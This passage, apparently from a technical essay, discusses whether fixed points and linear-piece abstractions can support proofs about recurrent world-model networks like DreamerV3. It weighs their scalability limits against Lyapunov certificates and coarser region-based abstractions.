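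The main argument against using fixed points in the proof is that most of the proof concerns states away from them. In the one-unit example, eight of the 11 pieces are away from any fixed point, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of units, as does the number of interval boxes. Mathiesen and colleagues place their pieces without finding any fixed points. A world model may also spend little time near its fixed points, since they move whenever the action changes. Errors last longest in the model's slow directions, which store information.

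Abate says scalability is the main weakness of abstractions in general, and recommends certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, when an abstraction would be too large. However, finding a certificate for a large network is also difficult.

For a network as large as DreamerV3, these objections currently outweigh the advantages. A covering by linear pieces is infeasible, and nobody has shown that the network's state can be reduced to a few variables with a small proved error. Fixed points are more promising as a guide to a much coarser abstraction that needs no linear models, like the three-state one for the one-unit network. A similar abstraction of a larger network would need a proof that no allowed action or random code can move the state out of its region, but it would not have to predict the state's exact path within that region.
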